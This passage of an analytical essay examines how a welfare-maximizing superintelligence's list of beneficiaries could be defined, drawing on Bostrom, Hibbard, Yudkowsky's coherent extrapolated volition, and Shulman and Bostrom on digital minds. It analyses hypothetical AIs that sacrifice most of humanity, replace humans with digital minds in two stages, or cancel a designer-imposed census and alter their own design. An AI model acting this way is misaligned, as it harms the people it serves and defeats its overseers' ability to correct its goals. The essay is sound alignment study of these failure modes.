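which holds for any *x* below about 97 percent. If life after the launch were also twice as good, the limit would be 98.6 percent. If medicine added only 20 years, it would be 33 percent.

Bostrom wrote on LessWrong that he picked the figure of 1,400 years "somewhat arbitrarily", to illustrate that life expectancy can rise even when the risk is high. IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* reports that, in an interview released in November 2026, he described 1,200 to 1,400 years as perhaps a conservative lower bound. Bernard Williams would have doubted the value of the later centuries, since he thought that nobody could keep their character and stay attached to life forever. Bostrom rejects the related view that a life is more or less full at about seventy. People may want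 no more years because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which the AI is supposed to cure. Even so, in a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

The later models let people wait while researchers make the AI safer. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is about eight months when the risk starts at 20 percent and a little over nine years when it starts at 50 percent. With no progress on safety, discounting future years at 3 percent a year lowers the highest risk worth taking from 97 percent to about 44 percent. Bostrom's more detailed models often favor reaching the necessary capability quickly and then pausing for months or a few years, when researchers can study the actual system.

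Bostrom's main argument for speed is that waiting isn't safe either, since about 170,000 people die every day. But the simple timing model overstates how many people would die during a wait. It uses a constant 2.5 percent annual chance of death for everyone, which would mean 200 million deaths a year among 8 billion people. At 170,000 a day, the actual number is about 62 million a year. With that lower rate, the same formula gives a wait of about eleven years instead of eight months. The death rate would rise as the present population aged, so the right answer is probably somewhere in between, but the case for launching within months depends heavily on the 2.5 percent assumption.

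### Killing 97 percent for the sake of 3 percent

Bostrom notes that the risk in the model can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies at launch. A commenter on LessWrong pointed out that the simplest model would then favor an AI killing 97 percent of people (7.76 billion) if this let the other 3 percent (240 million) live 1,400 years each. The average would be 0.03 × 1,400 = 42 years, more than the 40 that people have now.

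Bostrom replied that the model shows only when life expectancy goes up, not that a 97 percent risk is acceptable. In the model, it doesn't matter how the years are distributed, and the thousandth year of a life is worth no less than the fortieth. Bostrom also said that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from allowing technology to progress, even if the outcomes are the same. A lottery would also leave people with very unequal lives, even though their chances were equal.

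These are fair replies on behalf of the paper, which Bostrom says does not by itself support any policy. They are less help to designers who want an AI to maximize a sum of life-years, because that sum leaves out the difference between killing people and letting a risky technology go ahead. Diminishing returns to extra years only change the share of people such an AI would kill for the sake of the rest. With the curve Bostrom takes as typical, and no discounting, 1,400 years are worth about 14 times as much as 40, instead of 35 times. An AI using that curve would refuse to kill 97 percent of people for the sake of the remaining 3 percent, but it would kill 90 percent for the remaining 10.

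Giving priority to the worse off doesn't reliably help either. Bostrom finds that it favors an earlier launch, because the old and the sick have less to lose and can't wait for better odds. Another commenter wondered whether only 3,000 billionaires would get the longer lives. That would raise the world's average lifespan by only about four and a half hours, but the gain would total some 4 million years of life, and an AI maximizing the unweighted total would let about 100,000 other people die to secure it.

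The results also depend on how much people care about future generations. The commenter who proposed the 97 percent deal recalculated the launch dates for people willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for those generations. In the case with a 20 percent risk, the wait grew from eight months to eleven years. Bostrom thought younger people's concern for their parents and grandparents might roughly cancel older people's concern for their grandchildren, but that argument covers only relatives who are already alive.

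### Which baseline

A floor rules out the 97 percent deal if the AI knows who the victims will be, but how much it protects people beyond that depends on where the designers set it. The obvious baseline is the life each person would have had without the AI. If a patient would have died in a week, an AI that could cure her would be free to let her die at the end of that week and use the resources elsewhere. Within about a century, it would owe almost nothing to anyone now alive.

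This baseline has a worse problem if the designers measure it in pleasure. Someone with 1,000 units of pleasure ahead of them could receive all 1,000 in one intense afternoon, after which the AI could kill them painlessly. They would have lost no pleasure compared with the life they would have had without the AI. With hedonium, the AI could produce that afternoon using few resources. A floor therefore has to cover continued life as well as total welfare, or compare death with what the AI could still do for the person.

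The highest possible baseline is the best life the AI could give each person. The AI can't give everyone that life, because one person's best life might use resources that another's also needs. A more workable baseline is the life each person could have if the AI divided its resources equally among the beneficiaries. Under this baseline, the AI couldn't neglect the patient with a week to live if her share was enough to cure her. Nor could it compensate her for being replaced by giving her an afternoon of bliss if her share could support centuries of life. But the AI could still convert her into something much happier if the result still counted as her.

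### What a floor can say about risk

If the rule forbids any chance of leaving someone below the baseline, it forbids every option, including doing nothing, because no AI could guarantee that nobody falls below it. For example, sending an ambulance slightly endangers pedestrians, and not sending it endangers the patient.

Designers could apply the floor to expected years of life instead, but that would again allow most of the 97 percent deal. Suppose the baseline is life without AI, and the person with the most to lose has 80 years left. A launch with a 94 percent chance of killing everyone gives that person an expectation of 84 years, so nobody falls below the floor. The floor would also let the AI kill 94 percent of people by lottery, though it would stop the AI from singling out victims in advance.

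A limit on the probability of death would be stricter. It has to cover all of the AI's conduct together, because an AI that imposed a one-in-a-million risk on someone a million times would have a 63 percent chance of killing them. It should also count the risks that the AI removes, or it would rule out vaccines and surgery. Even a low limit allows many deaths in a large population. If each of 8 billion people faces an added risk of one in a thousand, about 8 million would be expected to die. For a healthy 20-year-old, a 1 percent risk of extinction at launch is about equal to the ordinary risk of dying over fourteen years. An 80-year-old may face more than that in a single year, so a limit on added risk would mainly protect the young.

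### Whether one refusal can block everything

A strict floor rules out a plan that would benefit billions if it would leave even one person too badly off, whether or not that person objects or even knows about the plan. A rule that requires consent is different because someone could refuse a plan that would be good for them.

Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, criticizes Bostrom for saying nothing about consent. He suspects that most people would be appalled by an offer of a thousand years of life at even a 1 percent risk of an AI apocalypse. But requiring everyone's consent would amount to a complete ban on superintelligence, which he thinks may be too much, so he asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom partly answered a similar complaint on LessWrong. He said that an analysis of the tradeoffs can inform whoever ought to make the choice, just as it can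 inform a patient who has the final say over surgery.

Futurism's *Matrix Math* quotes Bostrom as irked by critics who say that building AI will kill them and their children, "and how dare you". Theirs is an individual complaint, which carries almost no weight in a sum over 8 billion people. But a dying patient whom only the AI could save also has a complaint, against anyone who delays it. Whether that complaint counts under the floor depends on the baseline. If the baseline is life without the AI, the patient has no claim to a launch, and the healthy can block it even if the patient dies as a result.

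Under many plans, the AI could exempt people who refuse, leaving them their bodies and their share of resources, and rebuild or rejuvenate only those who agreed. Nobody can opt out of a risk of extinction, so either everyone gets a veto or some people decide for others. Häggström's majority rule is a reasonable compromise when the danger falls on everyone alike. But unless each person is also guaranteed some minimum protection, it would let seven billion people vote to sacrifice the other billion.

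## A fixed list of beneficiaries

A minimum guarantee for every existing person needs a list of the people it covers. The simplest design lists everyone alive on a given date and has the AI serve only them for as long as it runs. Unlike a presentist AI, which would start to count new minds as soon as they existed, this AI would never count them. If someone made hedonium in the AI's second year, its pleasure would still have no weight in the third.

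The designers can define the list by a description, without knowing anyone's name. A description such as "every human alive at midnight UTC on 1 January 2030" covers people whom no government has registered, but the AI then has to decide whether a fetus or a patient with no brain activity counts. A register of names would settle those cases in advance but would leave some people out.

### Hibbard's formal version

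*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard 2015) gives a two-stage mathematical design for an AI of this kind. First, a system that takes no actions of its own learns a model of the world, partly by watching each person talk to their own AI companion. Then a second agent uses the model to decide how to act. This agent serves a set of people, D, which the designers fix when they create the agent.

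To evaluate a possible future, the agent asks a simulated version of each person in D to explore it and score it, then combines the scores:

u(h′, z′, hₓ) = Σ f(u_d(hₓ)(h_d(z′))) / |D|

- D is the set of people on the list, d is any one of them, and |D| is how many there are.
- h′ is a possible history of the agent's actions and observations, running from the past into the future.
- z′ is one detailed course of events in the agent's model of the world that fits h′.
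- h_d(z′) is person d's own history of dealings with the world in that course of events.
- hₓ is the history up to the moment at which the agent reads people's values.
- u_d(hₓ) stands for d's values at that moment. Applied to h_d(z′), it gives a score between 0 and 1.
- f adjusts each score. It rises as the score rises, but more and more slowly, so the agent achieves more by raising a low score than by raising a high one by the same amount.
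- Σ adds up the adjusted scores of everyone in D, and u is the resulting value of the future.

Several courses of events may fit the same history, so the agent averages u over them, giving more weight to the more likely ones. Parents or guardians supply the scores for young children. Hibbard compares f to progressive taxation. Without f, the formula is a plain average.

While D stays the same, dividing by |D| does not change what the agent chooses, because total and average welfare over a fixed list rank every future in the same order. Their rankings can differ greatly when population size varies.

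Hibbard fixes D at the start because a set drawn from the future would reward the agent for creating people who are easier to please. Suppose three people score a future at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, for an average of 0.6. If newcomers counted, the agent could create seven people who would give any future a 1, and the average would rise to 0.88. If it then got rid of the original three, the average would be 1. Replacement therefore pays under an average as well as under a sum. (For a similar reason, the agent uses the values people hold now, so that it gains nothing by changing what they want.)

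In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, Moret warns of the same problem in a scheme that counts everyone who would exist after the AI acts. The AI could make huge numbers of digital minds with very simple wishes, and those wishes could outweigh everything humans and animals want.

### When someone on the list dies

A fixed list needs a rule for deaths, and the obvious rule is dangerous. If the agent deletes people when they die, it can raise the average by letting the dissatisfied die. Hibbard instead keeps dead members on the list and scores them 0. With the same three people:

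| | First | Second | Third | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three alive | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.60 |
| Third dies and the agent deletes them | 0.9 | 0.8 | – | 0.85 |
| Third dies and the agent scores them 0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.57 |

The agent gains from the third person's death if that person is deleted, and loses if they are counted as zero. Hibbard also considers deleting people only after they have actually died, just before the agent works out its next action. The agent would then have no reason to cause deaths, since its current calculation would still include everybody. But it would delete people because it was designed to, not because its goals recommended it. Hibbard warns that such a mismatch may lead an agent to change its own design.

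Counting the dead as zero removes the reward for killing unhappy people, but it is a weak penalty when they are already badly off. The third person's death lowers the total by only 0.1, so a plain average favors it if the other two each gain 0.06 as a result. The function f helps. Hibbard doesn't specify it exactly, but f(v) = v(3 − v)/2 meets the stated conditions. With that function, the average is 0.657 while all three live and 0.633 if the third dies and the others gain 0.06 each, so the agent keeps the third alive. On a list of 8 billion, however, tiny gains to everyone else could still outweigh one person's life, because the rule doesn't guarantee anyone a minimum.

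Hibbard considered maximizing the lowest score on the list, which is close to setting a floor, but rejected this partly because of deaths. If the dead score 0, then after one death the lowest score is 0 whatever the agent does, so the agent has no reason to help anyone. If the agent ignores the dead, it can raise the lowest score by killing the person who has that score. A floor on a fixed list therefore has to treat a death the AI could have prevented as a violation, and still protect the survivors afterward.

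The zero rule also has a gap, because it applies only to people who are already dead when the agent reads values. Someone alive at that moment can give any score to a future in which they have died. A mother might give a high score to a future in which she had died saving her child. In the same way, someone on the list who wanted hedonium to replace humanity would add to the case for it. Hibbard's list determines whose judgment counts, and it rules out replacement only as long as the people on it oppose replacement.

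### Letting members admit others

Hibbard's equations never change D, but Hibbard thinks it should change eventually because people will. An AI that served only their old values would be a catastrophe, much as if the prejudices of past centuries governed the world today. As one approach, Hibbard suggests that the current members of D decide by consensus who counts as human. They could then admit beings "created by novel means" who deserve to have their values represented.

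Hibbard doesn't define consensus. If it means unanimity, one stubborn member could shut out every child born after the starting date. If it means a large majority, an unpopular group could be left out. The members would also be judging who is human, which is different from judging whom it is safe to admit. A digital copy of a person might easily count as human, and a billion copies could then outvote everyone else.

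Admitting newcomers to the list also brings back some of the original incentive, because the agent can influence which candidates exist. In a later chapter, Hibbard adds a filter that gives no credit for actions that raise the score by changing human values, either by altering existing people or creating new ones who are easier to please. Problems that arise after newcomers join apply only to rolling lists.

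### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky's proposal in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) also starts with everyone alive. He explains the idea with a man called Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his request without helping him, since he would have asked for box B if he had known. For larger questions, the AI would model each person's mind and estimate what that person would want after learning more, thinking for longer and growing up further with others. It would then act where those wishes agreed.

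Yudkowsky would fix the starting population only for the first round. Programmers would begin with the billions of humans alive at the time, and the majority, as extrapolated, would decide whether to include chimpanzees in the next round. Like Hibbard's consensus rule, this lets members amend the list, but it relies on what people would decide if they were wiser, whereas Hibbard would ask them as they are.

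In the Arbital article, Yudkowsky defends the choice of living humans against several alternatives. Including all mammals might be a mistake that could not easily be undone, and a squirrel's extrapolated wishes might be very strange. If animals do deserve a say, well-informed humans can give them one. They could include the dead in the same way, and the dead can't withdraw their support from the project if they are left out. Living people are also a "Schelling" boundary, one that everybody can settle on because it stands out. Young children and uncontacted tribes have no power to object either, but Yudkowsky includes them because they will be present in the future and because ignoring powerless living people seems worse than ignoring the dead.

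A commenter on the article doubted that the boundary stands out so clearly. A rich person might want votes in proportion to current influence, a traditionalist might want equal votes for everyone who has ever lived, and someone with many children might want votes for future generations, and each could argue for their choice. The commenter added that equal votes seemed unlikely to avoid a conflict with the researchers, investors and regulators involved, since nearly all of them would lose much of their influence.

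Whether coherent extrapolated volition would prevent replacement depends on what people would want after reflection. Yudkowsky originally proposed that it should take less agreement to stop something than to bring it about, and that a strong preference held by 10 percent of people might counter a weak one held by 60 percent. Under those rules, a determined minority could probably keep humanity from becoming hedonium. But later in the same 2004 essay, he treats the rules as optional, because they might make it too hard for people to replace the programmers' first attempt with something better.

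*Positive Alignment* (2026) counts the proposal as a precursor, but does not assume that human flourishing leads to a single coherent endpoint. *Position* (2026) objects that the proposal has no standard of correctness beyond what people would want, and argues for constraints, such as honesty, that even people's idealized wishes could not override. A ban on replacing people could be another such constraint, which would hold even if everyone's idealized wishes favored hedonium.

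### The dispute over who is in the starting population

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, thinks the biggest open question in coherent extrapolated volition is whose values to start from. He finds "everyone now alive" an unsatisfying answer because people can manipulate who is in that group. Anyone who knows that the living will shape the future has a reason to prolong the lives of people who share their values and to neglect the rest. This undermines one of Yudkowsky's aims, to give people no motive to fight over how the process starts.

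Hubinger also objects that the boundary depends on luck. It includes someone born yesterday but not someone who died last week, and it is hard to see why a few days should matter morally. Hubinger also worries that the present generation might treat later people very unjustly, including people who could have existed but never will.

Hubinger's remedy has two stages. The AI would first work out which kinds of being present people would, on reflection, want to count as human. It would then work out what everyone in that class would want on reflection, this time on all questions. The people alive at the start would choose the definition but have no special status after that. Hubinger accepts that ordinary coherent extrapolated volition might reach the same result without the extra stage, but thinks that including it would remove some bad incentives.

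Including possible people among the beneficiaries gives up most of the protection against replacement that a fixed list provides. People who will exist only if the AI creates them could vastly outnumber the living, and many would presumably want to exist. Hedonium might not qualify as a beneficiary, since it has no memories or plans. But human minds that can run on computers using few resources probably would, and they might want the AI to use existing people's resources to create them.

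One reply to Hubinger is that the procedure may need a list fixed at an exact time. People are born, grow up and die while the AI is calculating, and if it had to start again each time, it might never finish. On this view, people on the list who care about past and future generations will ensure that those generations are treated decently. Nor would the incentive to manipulate the list be new, since war and murder already change who is alive and people already have reasons to commit them. Another reply is that locking in a separate first stage could make matters worse, because a powerful faction that disliked the rule would have more reason to seize control beforehand.

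The timestamp helps against manipulation only if designers choose it carefully. A date announced ten years ahead gives people ten years to influence who will be alive on it. If the date has already passed when designers announce it, nobody can change the list. Killing someone before the AI has modeled their mind could still keep their wishes from being counted, so the AI would have to model everyone on the list soon after the announcement or else estimate what the dead would have wanted.

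### The costs of closing the list

Children born after the list's cutoff date would have no standing of their own. More than 100 million children are born every year, so within about ten years a billion people would depend on the goodwill of those on the list. Yudkowsky's reason for including infants, that they will be present in the future, applies equally to a child born a week after the cutoff.

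How well members' goodwill protects such a child depends on what the mandate measures. Under a mandate that counts only members' pleasure, a sick child matters to the AI only because her parents would grieve. The AI could cure her or dull their grief, whichever took fewer resources. Hibbard and Yudkowsky count what members want, and parents want their child to live. This protects her much better, but only if someone on the list cares about her.

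Moret argues that concern of this kind is not enough. If an AI extrapolated only the wishes of men, or only those of its developer's chief executive, those people might come to care about everybody else after enough reflection, but few of us would accept the risk that they wouldn't. Moret makes this comparison to argue for including animals and digital minds, and it seems at least as convincing for humans born later.

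On Arbital, Yudkowsky considers an extreme version of the problem, in which perhaps 90 percent of people, however well informed, would want to be able to own artificial people and hurt them. As a check, the AI would work out whether the people who had contributed to the project would accept the result on reflection. If not, it would recalculate, leaving out any part of people's wishes that would disregard others if given unchecked power. If the contributors would reject that result too, the AI would shut down. This might spare outsiders the worst treatment, but it would give a small group of insiders a veto.

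The other large drawback is that the mandate ends when the last member dies. With ordinary lifespans, that would take about 120 years. If medicine kept the annual risk of death at 0.07 percent, as in Bostrom's model, a list of 8 billion would last roughly 32,000 years. Well before the end, the AI would be working only for a few survivors in a world that might contain billions of other people, and the last survivor would be close to a dictator.

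After that, under Hibbard's rule, everyone on the list would score 0 in every future, so the AI would have no reason to prefer a flourishing civilization to hedonium or to an empty planet. If the designers instead had it consult the values it recorded on the first day, the mandate would never lapse, but dead people's values would govern the living. The designers could avoid both results by requiring the AI to hand over its powers while many people on the list were still alive, provided someone trustworthy was there to receive them.

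### What current AI companies specify

AI companies' published guidelines for their models' behavior describe beneficiaries much more loosely. In *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), Anthropic says it wants its model Claude to help the businesses and individuals who use it, and to care about "humanity as a whole". That phrase does not specify a date and leaves open whether humanity includes people not yet born. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* likewise refers to the company's mission of benefiting "all of humanity".

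OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) says that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one its models should pursue autonomously. The models are meant to follow a chain of command made up of the specification and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. Such a model has less need for a list of beneficiaries, because it isn't supposed to decide what would serve humanity best. An AI with a mandate to maximize the welfare of existing people would constantly have to decide what would serve them best, so it would need to know who they were.

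## A rolling list of beneficiaries, and replacement in two stages

A rolling list changes as people are born and die. The simplest version is a yearly census. Every January the AI lists everyone alive, and it serves only those people until the next census. Newborns join the list within a year, and the mandate lasts as long as there is anyone to serve.

Updating would also let designers correct mistakes that an AI with a fixed mandate would keep. Hibbard (2014) points out that an AI must infer what people value from limited data with limited computing power, so its first estimate will only approximate what the designers meant.

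Digital minds are a harder case, but a permanent ban on listing them is difficult to defend. Shulman and Bostrom test such rules against two principles that Bostrom set out earlier with Yudkowsky. Under these principles, two beings that function the same way and have the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came into existence. A list that admitted every baby but no digital mind would breach the principles if some digital minds were just like human ones. Many people think they may favor members of their own community, but that wouldn't exclude all digital minds either. Shulman and Bostrom note that an AI that works as someone's adviser or assistant may have closer ties to that person than a human stranger on the other side of the world does.

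Fairness therefore favors a rolling list. The trouble is that the AI can influence next year's list through what it creates this year.

### Two steps that each serve the people on the list

Suppose the AI maximizes the sum of welfare over everyone on the current list. At first the list contains 8 billion humans. Each has one unit of resources and will get 1,000 units of welfare from it over the rest of their life. A blissful digital mind would get a million units of welfare from the same resources.

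At stage one, the AI builds 80 billion of these minds from matter that no human was using, and gives each a hundredth of a unit of resources. The humans lose nothing. At stage two, the census adds the new minds to the list, and the AI considers what to do with the humans' resources.

| Welfare from now on, in trillions of units | Stage one: no new minds | Stage one: new minds | Stage two: humans keep their resources | Stage two: minds receive them |
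|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| New minds | none | 800, not counted | 800 | 8,800 |
| **Sum over the current list** | **8** | **8** | **808** | **8,800** |

At stage one the two options tie, so the AI may build the minds. If the minds would also do useful work that raises each human's welfare from 1,000 to 1,010, the AI must build them. At stage two it takes everything the humans have, for a gain of 7,992 trillion units. An AI that had counted hedonium from the start would have replaced the humans for the same gain, so the safeguard has only delayed replacement by a year.

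The AI judges each stage separately, by the interests of those who exist at the time, and each stage passes. It would have rejected the two stages as a single plan, because the humans end up with almost nothing. Presentism allows stage two because the new minds are alive by then, and necessitarianism allows it because they exist whichever option the AI chooses.

### How newcomers could use so many resources

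Stage two works only if minds that already exist can benefit from more resources. A well-fed human gains little from more food, but a digital mind with more hardware can run faster and fit more experience into each calendar year. Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds could run at least thousands of times faster than human ones, and that the cost would at first rise roughly in proportion to the speed. They note that this matters especially for person-affecting views, because the benefit goes to minds that already exist.

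In the example, each of the 80 billion minds would receive another tenth of a unit of resources and could then run eleven times as fast. Only steeply diminishing returns would save the humans. The AI would move the resources even if the minds gained only 9 trillion units of welfare from them instead of 8,000 trillion.

Digital minds could also multiply very quickly. Software can copy itself exactly, so Shulman and Bostrom expect that population changes that would take humans centuries could happen within a fraction of a lifetime. A million minds that doubled in number every month would pass 80 billion in under a year and a half. An owner could also delete a mind and immediately replace it with a fully developed one of the latest design, and there might be commercial pressure to do so often. The minds would then have short lives even though they could live for a very long time, and Shulman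 and Bostrom think this could give them an especially strong claim to resources that would extend their lives.

The newcomers need not be numerous, because minds could also vary in size. The most efficient population is a vast number of tiny minds if welfare rises more slowly than resource use as minds get larger, and a few giant minds if it rises faster. Shulman and Bostrom think it would be something of a coincidence if human-sized minds were best. They add that some digital minds might have a higher moral status than humans, so that their interests would count for more than equal human interests, though this is more controversial. Some of these possibilities may be mistaken, but any one of them could be enough to change the balance of interests at stage two.

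### Why the AI might refuse, or fight the update

A policy is time-inconsistent if an agent following it will later abandon a plan that looks best now, even if nothing unexpected happens. A rolling list has this problem because the AI's aims change with every census.

An AI that looks only one stage ahead builds the minds. So does one that looks further ahead but wrongly assumes that it will always serve the present list. It intends to protect the humans at stage two, but its goal changes when the census updates the list.

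An AI that predicts the census correctly and cares only about present members has three options. It can build no minds, which is worth 8 trillion to the humans. It can build them and let the census go ahead, which is worth almost nothing. Or it can build them and stop the census, which is worth 8.08 trillion if the minds do the useful work described above. In that case the AI would choose the third option, keeping the minds as workers and permanently denying them standing.

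Hibbard warned of this mismatch between an agent's design and its goals in the case of deleting the dead. According to Hibbard, the researcher Stuart Armstrong calls it "motivated value selection". Hibbard prefers to call it an inconsistency between an agent's utility function and its definition, because the same thing can happen with constraints. An agent that maximizes something subject to a constraint has a reason to remove the constraint.

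Hibbard also proves that, under idealized conditions, an agent of this kind will not choose to change its own utility function. It judges any successor by the function it has now, and by that measure a successor with different aims can't do better. The proof assumes that the agent has enough computing power and that the world can affect it only through its observations and actions. The proof suggests that the agent would never choose a census itself, but it doesn't cover a census that designers impose, because that happens regardless of what the agent would choose.

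Hibbard's solution is an agent that learns from its own record how well past actions turned out, as judged by a utility function that kept changing. The agent takes the action with the highest predicted value, without planning further ahead. Hibbard argues that it has no reason to resist the changes, since they are part of what it has learned to predict.

On its own, this design might lead the AI to carry out stage one. Hibbard's filter against making people easier to please could prevent that. It compares the ratings people give a stretch of history just before an action with the ratings people give the same stretch after it. If the later ratings are higher, the action can get a value of zero. Suppose the 8 billion humans would rate the coming year at 0.6 out of 1, while the blissful minds would rate any year at 1. Once the minds are on the list, the average rating for the same year is 0.96,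 so the AI gets no credit for creating them.

This is an obstacle to two-stage replacement, but a crude one, because the AI would also get no credit for helping to raise a generation of children more contented than their parents. The AI also has to predict the value of new actions from old ones, and nothing in its record would resemble creating 80 billion minds.

### Broome's family and the question of commitment

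In Broome's example, parents with one child are considering a second, and they face the same inconsistency on a small scale. The parents have a welfare of 4 each. If they favored the first child, the children would have 6 and 1, and if they treated the children equally, each child would have 4.

| Sum of welfare | Favor the first child | Treat both equally |
|---|---|---|
| Existing family of three | 14 | 12 |
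| Family of four | 15 | 16 |

If the parents count only existing members, they should work toward the unequal plan until the second child is conceived and then try to undo it. Broome finds this implausible. He thinks the larger family's point of view should settle the choice from the beginning, since the second child will exist under either plan.

Dasgupta asked whether it would be defensible for the parents to commit in advance to the unequal plan, if they could. He gave no explicit answer, but Broome thinks the most plausible one is no. An AI makes this kind of commitment when it builds the minds and cancels the census that would add them to its list of beneficiaries. If Broome is right, the AI may not create newcomers on terms it could justify only by leaving them off the list.

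The AI would still be free not to create the newcomers. As in Dasgupta's two-step view, it could first rule out plans that would be unfair to the newcomers if they existed, and then choose the plan that is best for present members. In the example, it would rule out building the minds and excluding them, and would then refuse stage one.

This reasoning protects only the humans who are on the list when the AI decides. Shulman and Bostrom observe that, on a strict person-affecting view, there is presumably no duty to avoid creating super-beneficiaries if the people they would harm belong to a later generation, and who is born into that generation depends on the same choice. If stage two came 150 years after stage one and nobody now alive lived that long, a far-sighted AI that cared only about the list's present members would have no reason to refuse.

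### Replacement by attrition

Humans could also disappear without the AI taking anything from them, if they stopped having children, died at the usual age and left behind minds that need fewer resources. A human child and a digital mind both have a weight of zero until they exist, so the AI prefers whichever leaves more for the people on the list. In the example, a child needs one unit of resources and a digital mind needs a hundredth of a unit. The AI therefore has a reason to discourage births, unless the wishes of would-be parents outweigh the resources saved.

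An AI devoted to the humans alone would presumably cure aging, which would make this much slower. At the annual death risk of 0.07 percent in Bostrom's model, it would take about a thousand years for half of them to die. But once the list includes digital minds, the AI may no longer consider a cure worth the resources. If one unit of resources could give a patient 1,000 units of welfare through treatment, or give a digital mind a million through a faster computer, the AI would choose the computer. The patient would then die of a natural disease that the AI could have cured. Guaranteeing the patient at least the life they would have had without the AI does not prevent this.

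The economy could have a similar effect without any central decision. Shulman and Bostrom describe a world in which companies keep producing digital workers until wages fall to the cost of running one more. That wage might be too low for a human to live on.

Attrition isn't always objectionable. Each generation replaces the last, and a mandate to serve existing people doesn't cover children who never exist. If people freely chose digital successors, it would be hard to say whom the AI had wronged. The case is different if people die because the AI diverted their medicine to a use it considers better.

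### Consent of existing members

Designers could require the current members to approve each addition to the list. This would stop the 80 billion minds from joining automatically, and humans who understood stage two would probably vote against admitting them.

A majority rule can still fail over successive votes. Suppose the 8 billion humans admit 5 billion minds, confident that they will keep their majority. At the next vote, the newcomers can admit as many more minds as they like with the support of just over 1.5 billion humans, fewer than one in five. Requiring unanimity would prevent this, but it would also let a single person keep every baby off the list.

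Consent also means less if an AI can get it from almost anyone. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) imagine a "super-persuader" that could talk nearly any person or group into nearly any deal. They conclude that consent would no longer be enough to make many transactions acceptable, and that people would need stronger protection.

The timing of the vote matters greatly for the newcomers. Broome distinguishes a possible child from an outsider who wants to join a community. The outsider exists and may be worse off if refused, while a child who is never conceived has no interest in the matter. Voting against creating the minds therefore deprives none of them of anything, but creating them and then voting against admitting them leaves 80 billion beings with real interests and no standing.

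### Votes that copying can't multiply

If newly created minds get equal votes, whoever can create the most minds can win any election. Bostrom and colleagues describe three choices for a democracy in this position. It can deny some persons an equal vote, restrict the creation of new voters, or accept that people with money can buy political power by manufacturing supporters.

One way to take the first course is to make votes hereditary. When a voter creates a new mind or has a child, the two share the original vote, so the family can't increase its total political influence by multiplying. Another proposal, from the economist Robin Hanson, gives faster minds more votes. This would discourage people from running huge numbers of slow, cheap copies, but would favor minds that could afford fast computers.

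Neither rule settles what happens when the AI makes minds that have no parent with a vote to share. Voting rules also don't protect anyone from an AI that acts on a sum of welfare. Designers could apply the hereditary rule to the sum as well, but the results would be strange. Suppose a woman commissions 99 minds, and all hundred of them share her weight. Each then counts for a hundredth as much as an ordinary human. Because the minds get 1,000 times as much welfare from resources, the AI still values giving a unit of resources to one of them ten times as highly as giving it to her neighbor. The neighbor is safe only if the woman commissions at least a thousand minds. The woman is not safe however many she commissions, because she has the same weight as each of her minds and gets much less welfare from resources.

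Hibbard's scale, on which each member rates the future from 0 to 1, limits how much any one mind can count. Shulman and Bostrom note that methods of this kind mostly prevent beings from gaining influence through stronger desires, though they may give something as simple as a digital thermostat the same weight as a complex mind. Such methods also make the number of minds decisive. Even if stage two lowered each human's rating from 0.9 to 0, the total would rise as long as each of the 80 billion minds raised its rating by more than 0.09. With 800 billion minds, a gain of just over 0.009 each would be enough.

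Requiring newcomers to share votes seems tolerable, because a vote is a means of influence and having a smaller one need not hurt anybody. Shulman and Bostrom suggest asking whether people would accept the same rule for humans who could duplicate themselves at will, and they expect constitutions to adapt in some such way. Sharing moral weight is much harder to accept, because a mind's pain is no less bad when its creator has made 99 others.

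### Limits on creation

Restrictions on making new minds deal with the problem before those minds have any claim. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate why such limits need not be prejudice by imagining humans who could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a reactor. Societies would surely regulate this, perhaps by issuing permits or requiring would-be parents to post a bond large enough to meet the child's needs. Bostrom and colleagues similarly suggest that anyone who creates a mind should first set aside enough to give it a good life without further help.

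An endowment would prevent a population of destitute minds, but not two-stage replacement. The 80 billion minds in the example already have enough for blissful lives. They don't need the humans' resources, but the AI gives them those resources because they would benefit more than the humans. The rule works only if newcomers also can't claim anything from others beyond their endowment.

Capping the number of new minds is no more reliable. If each mind could use a thousand times its original hardware, about 800 million could absorb everything the humans own, and a single giant mind might be able to do the same. To protect the humans, a limit would have to restrict how much newcomers could gain at their expense, however many there were. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) similarly favors creating minds whose preferences, taken together, don't strongly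 conflict with those of the existing population, and gives this more importance for minds with greater power or higher moral status.

Since nobody has an interest in being created, these limits do the least harm to newcomers. On impersonal views, though, a future without super-beneficiaries may be a catastrophic waste. The limits are also hard to enforce. Bostrom and Shulman think society would need some way to govern what happens on any computer that could house such minds, including private ones. If someone made a billion minds illegally, those minds would still have interests. Bostrom and Shulman allow that the law might limit their political power to discourage others from doing the same, but deterrence is no reason to ignore their suffering.

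### A guaranteed share

The most direct way to protect existing people is to guarantee each of them a share of resources that later admissions can't reduce. The share has to be a fixed amount or a fixed fraction, not an equal division among everyone on the list. If the AI divided a fixed budget for basic incomes equally among 88 billion members, each human's payment would fall to an eleventh of what it had been. Humans would get even less if the AI spent the money wherever it bought the most benefit. Shulman and Bostrom point out that the payments would then go to digital minds, because a sum that keeps a human alive for a day might support a digital mind for a year.

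In the example, guaranteeing each human one unit of resources blocks stage two. By the AI's own measure, this is a large loss, because the sum stays at 808 trillion when it could have been 8,800 trillion. But if the AI later brings distant resources into use, raising the total to 80 trillion units, the humans' 8 billion will be only 0.01 percent of it.

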